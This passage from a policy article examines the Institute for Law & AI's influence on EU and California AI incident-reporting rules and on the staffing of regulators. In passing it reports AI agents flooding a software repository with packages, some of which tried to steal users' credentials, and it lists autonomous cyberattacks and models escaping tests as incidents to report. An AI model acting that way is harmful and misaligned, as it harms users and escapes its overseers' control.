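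OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office but did not report an incident from May 2026, in which its agents flooded a public software repository with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The Code had therefore not settled what developers must report.

Nothing public shows that Winter proposed the clause on cybersecurity breaches. If he did, his advice reached the text of an important EU document. A search found no official document naming him as an adviser, so the evidence for that role is LawAI's own account. LawAI's claim that he was an adviser is plausible because it specifies the person, the office and the chapter, and the AI Office could easily contradict it.

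There is better evidence that the work reached the European Parliament. On July 17, 2025, Winter spoke at a meeting of its special committee on protecting European democracy, and members of two other committees took part. He recommended that the EU require AI agents to follow the law and that it give the AI Office more capacity. LawAI's report links to Parliament's own recording, so anyone can check what he said.

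The appearance shows that members of Parliament heard the idea of law-following AI less than a year after the main article on it began to circulate, but not that they accepted it. A special committee can investigate and make recommendations but cannot pass laws, and normally only the Commission can propose them.

### Proposals for California's incident rules

California may soon provide a better test of LawAI's influence. Executive Order N-9-26 directed a state agency to recommend changes to SB 53, including a new definition of the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers must report. LawAI found three major defects in the existing rules. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft causes death or injury.

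LawAI wants developers to report certain events even when they cause no harm, including the theft of model weights and cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself. It would also apply this reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The state's emergency office could add new kinds of incident by regulation, compel testimony, and examine the systems involved.

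Because LawAI identifies the sections it would change, a reader can compare its proposal with any later bill. A bill that covers models escaping from a test would not show that legislators had used LawAI's work, because the executive order already called for a definition that covers loss of control. Less obvious details would be better signs, such as LawAI's suggestions that developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years and tell the state within 24 hours when a risk has risen substantially since their last report. If both appeared in a bill and no other group had proposed them, LawAI would have a good case that legislators had drawn on its proposal.

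### Alumni in government

Former LawAI staff and fellows can affect policy without citing the institute. Two former research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025. Two more research scholars and a former summer fellow had accepted offers to start in 2026. That would make five people in an office that employed about 125 in 2025. LawAI does not name them or describe their duties.

LawAI also says that former fellows have gone on to the British government's AI institute, now called the AI Security Institute, but again gives no names. Jade Leung, the best-known link, became the institute's chief technology officer after leaving LPP's board. Leung had already worked on AI governance at OpenAI, so LPP deserves little credit for her career. In the United States, former LPP fellow Alasdair Phillips-Robins later advised the Commerce Department on AI policy under President Biden.

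People also move from government to LawAI. Alexandra Jumper was a lawyer at the State Department before becoming a LawAI fellow and then joining its staff. Fellows sometimes meet serving officials, too. Speakers in the 2025 summer program included Max Katz, a policy adviser in the US Senate.

These moves do not fit any of the four levels, because an official who used to work at LawAI is not necessarily acting on its advice. A lawyer at the AI Office has to apply the AI Act and follow the Commission's instructions. But former LawAI staff may already know its arguments, trust its research and answer its emails sooner than a stranger's, and footnotes would not show any of this.

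### Whether these links improve the law

Congress has good reason to seek outside help. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute points out that civil servants do more of the policy work in parliamentary systems, whereas Congress has to write the laws. Yet few of its members or staff are close to the latest technology. Congress has created institutions to advise it, including CRS and GAO, but closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

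A specialist can catch mistakes that a busy staff member would miss. LawAI warned that the moratorium on state AI laws could cost states their existing broadband grants. This was useful to both sides, because a senator who supported the moratorium would also want to know if the text did something its sponsors had not intended. The AI Office needs similar expertise because it has to apply a definition of "serious incident" that legislators wrote for a different kind of product.

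The danger is that one group of people can influence a rule at every stage, from drafting to enforcement. Winter advised on the Safety and Security chapter and is general editor of LawAI's commentary on the EU's rules for general-purpose models. LawAI's article on incident reporting treats the Code and the Commission's guidelines as the most authoritative reading of the act short of a court ruling. Former LawAI scholars now work for the AI Office, which enforces the rules. If the office adopts LawAI's reading of an unclear provision, a company might reasonably ask how independently the office reached that view.

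This can cause problems even if nobody acts improperly. People who trained together may share assumptions about which risks matter most and miss an objection that a civil liberties lawyer or a small developer would raise immediately. The field is also small enough for the same experts to advise several governments. Yoshua Bengio, for example, chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU Code, reviewed California's draft report and spoke at LawAI's Summer Institute, all within about a year.

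LawAI's influence is easy to exaggerate. It was one of many organizations that commented in California, where businesses submitted at least a quarter of the comments. AI developers can afford far more lawyers and lobbyists than LawAI. If officials refused to hire or consult anyone with ties to the institute, they would lose some of the few lawyers who know this subject well and would depend more on the companies they regulate.

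Governments could reduce the danger by naming their outside advisers and asking lawyers with different assumptions to review the same text. LawAI could help by publishing its advice once a bill becomes public, if the client agrees. It has already published its comments to California and its memo on the moratorium, so critics can respond to them, which they cannot do with a private briefing.
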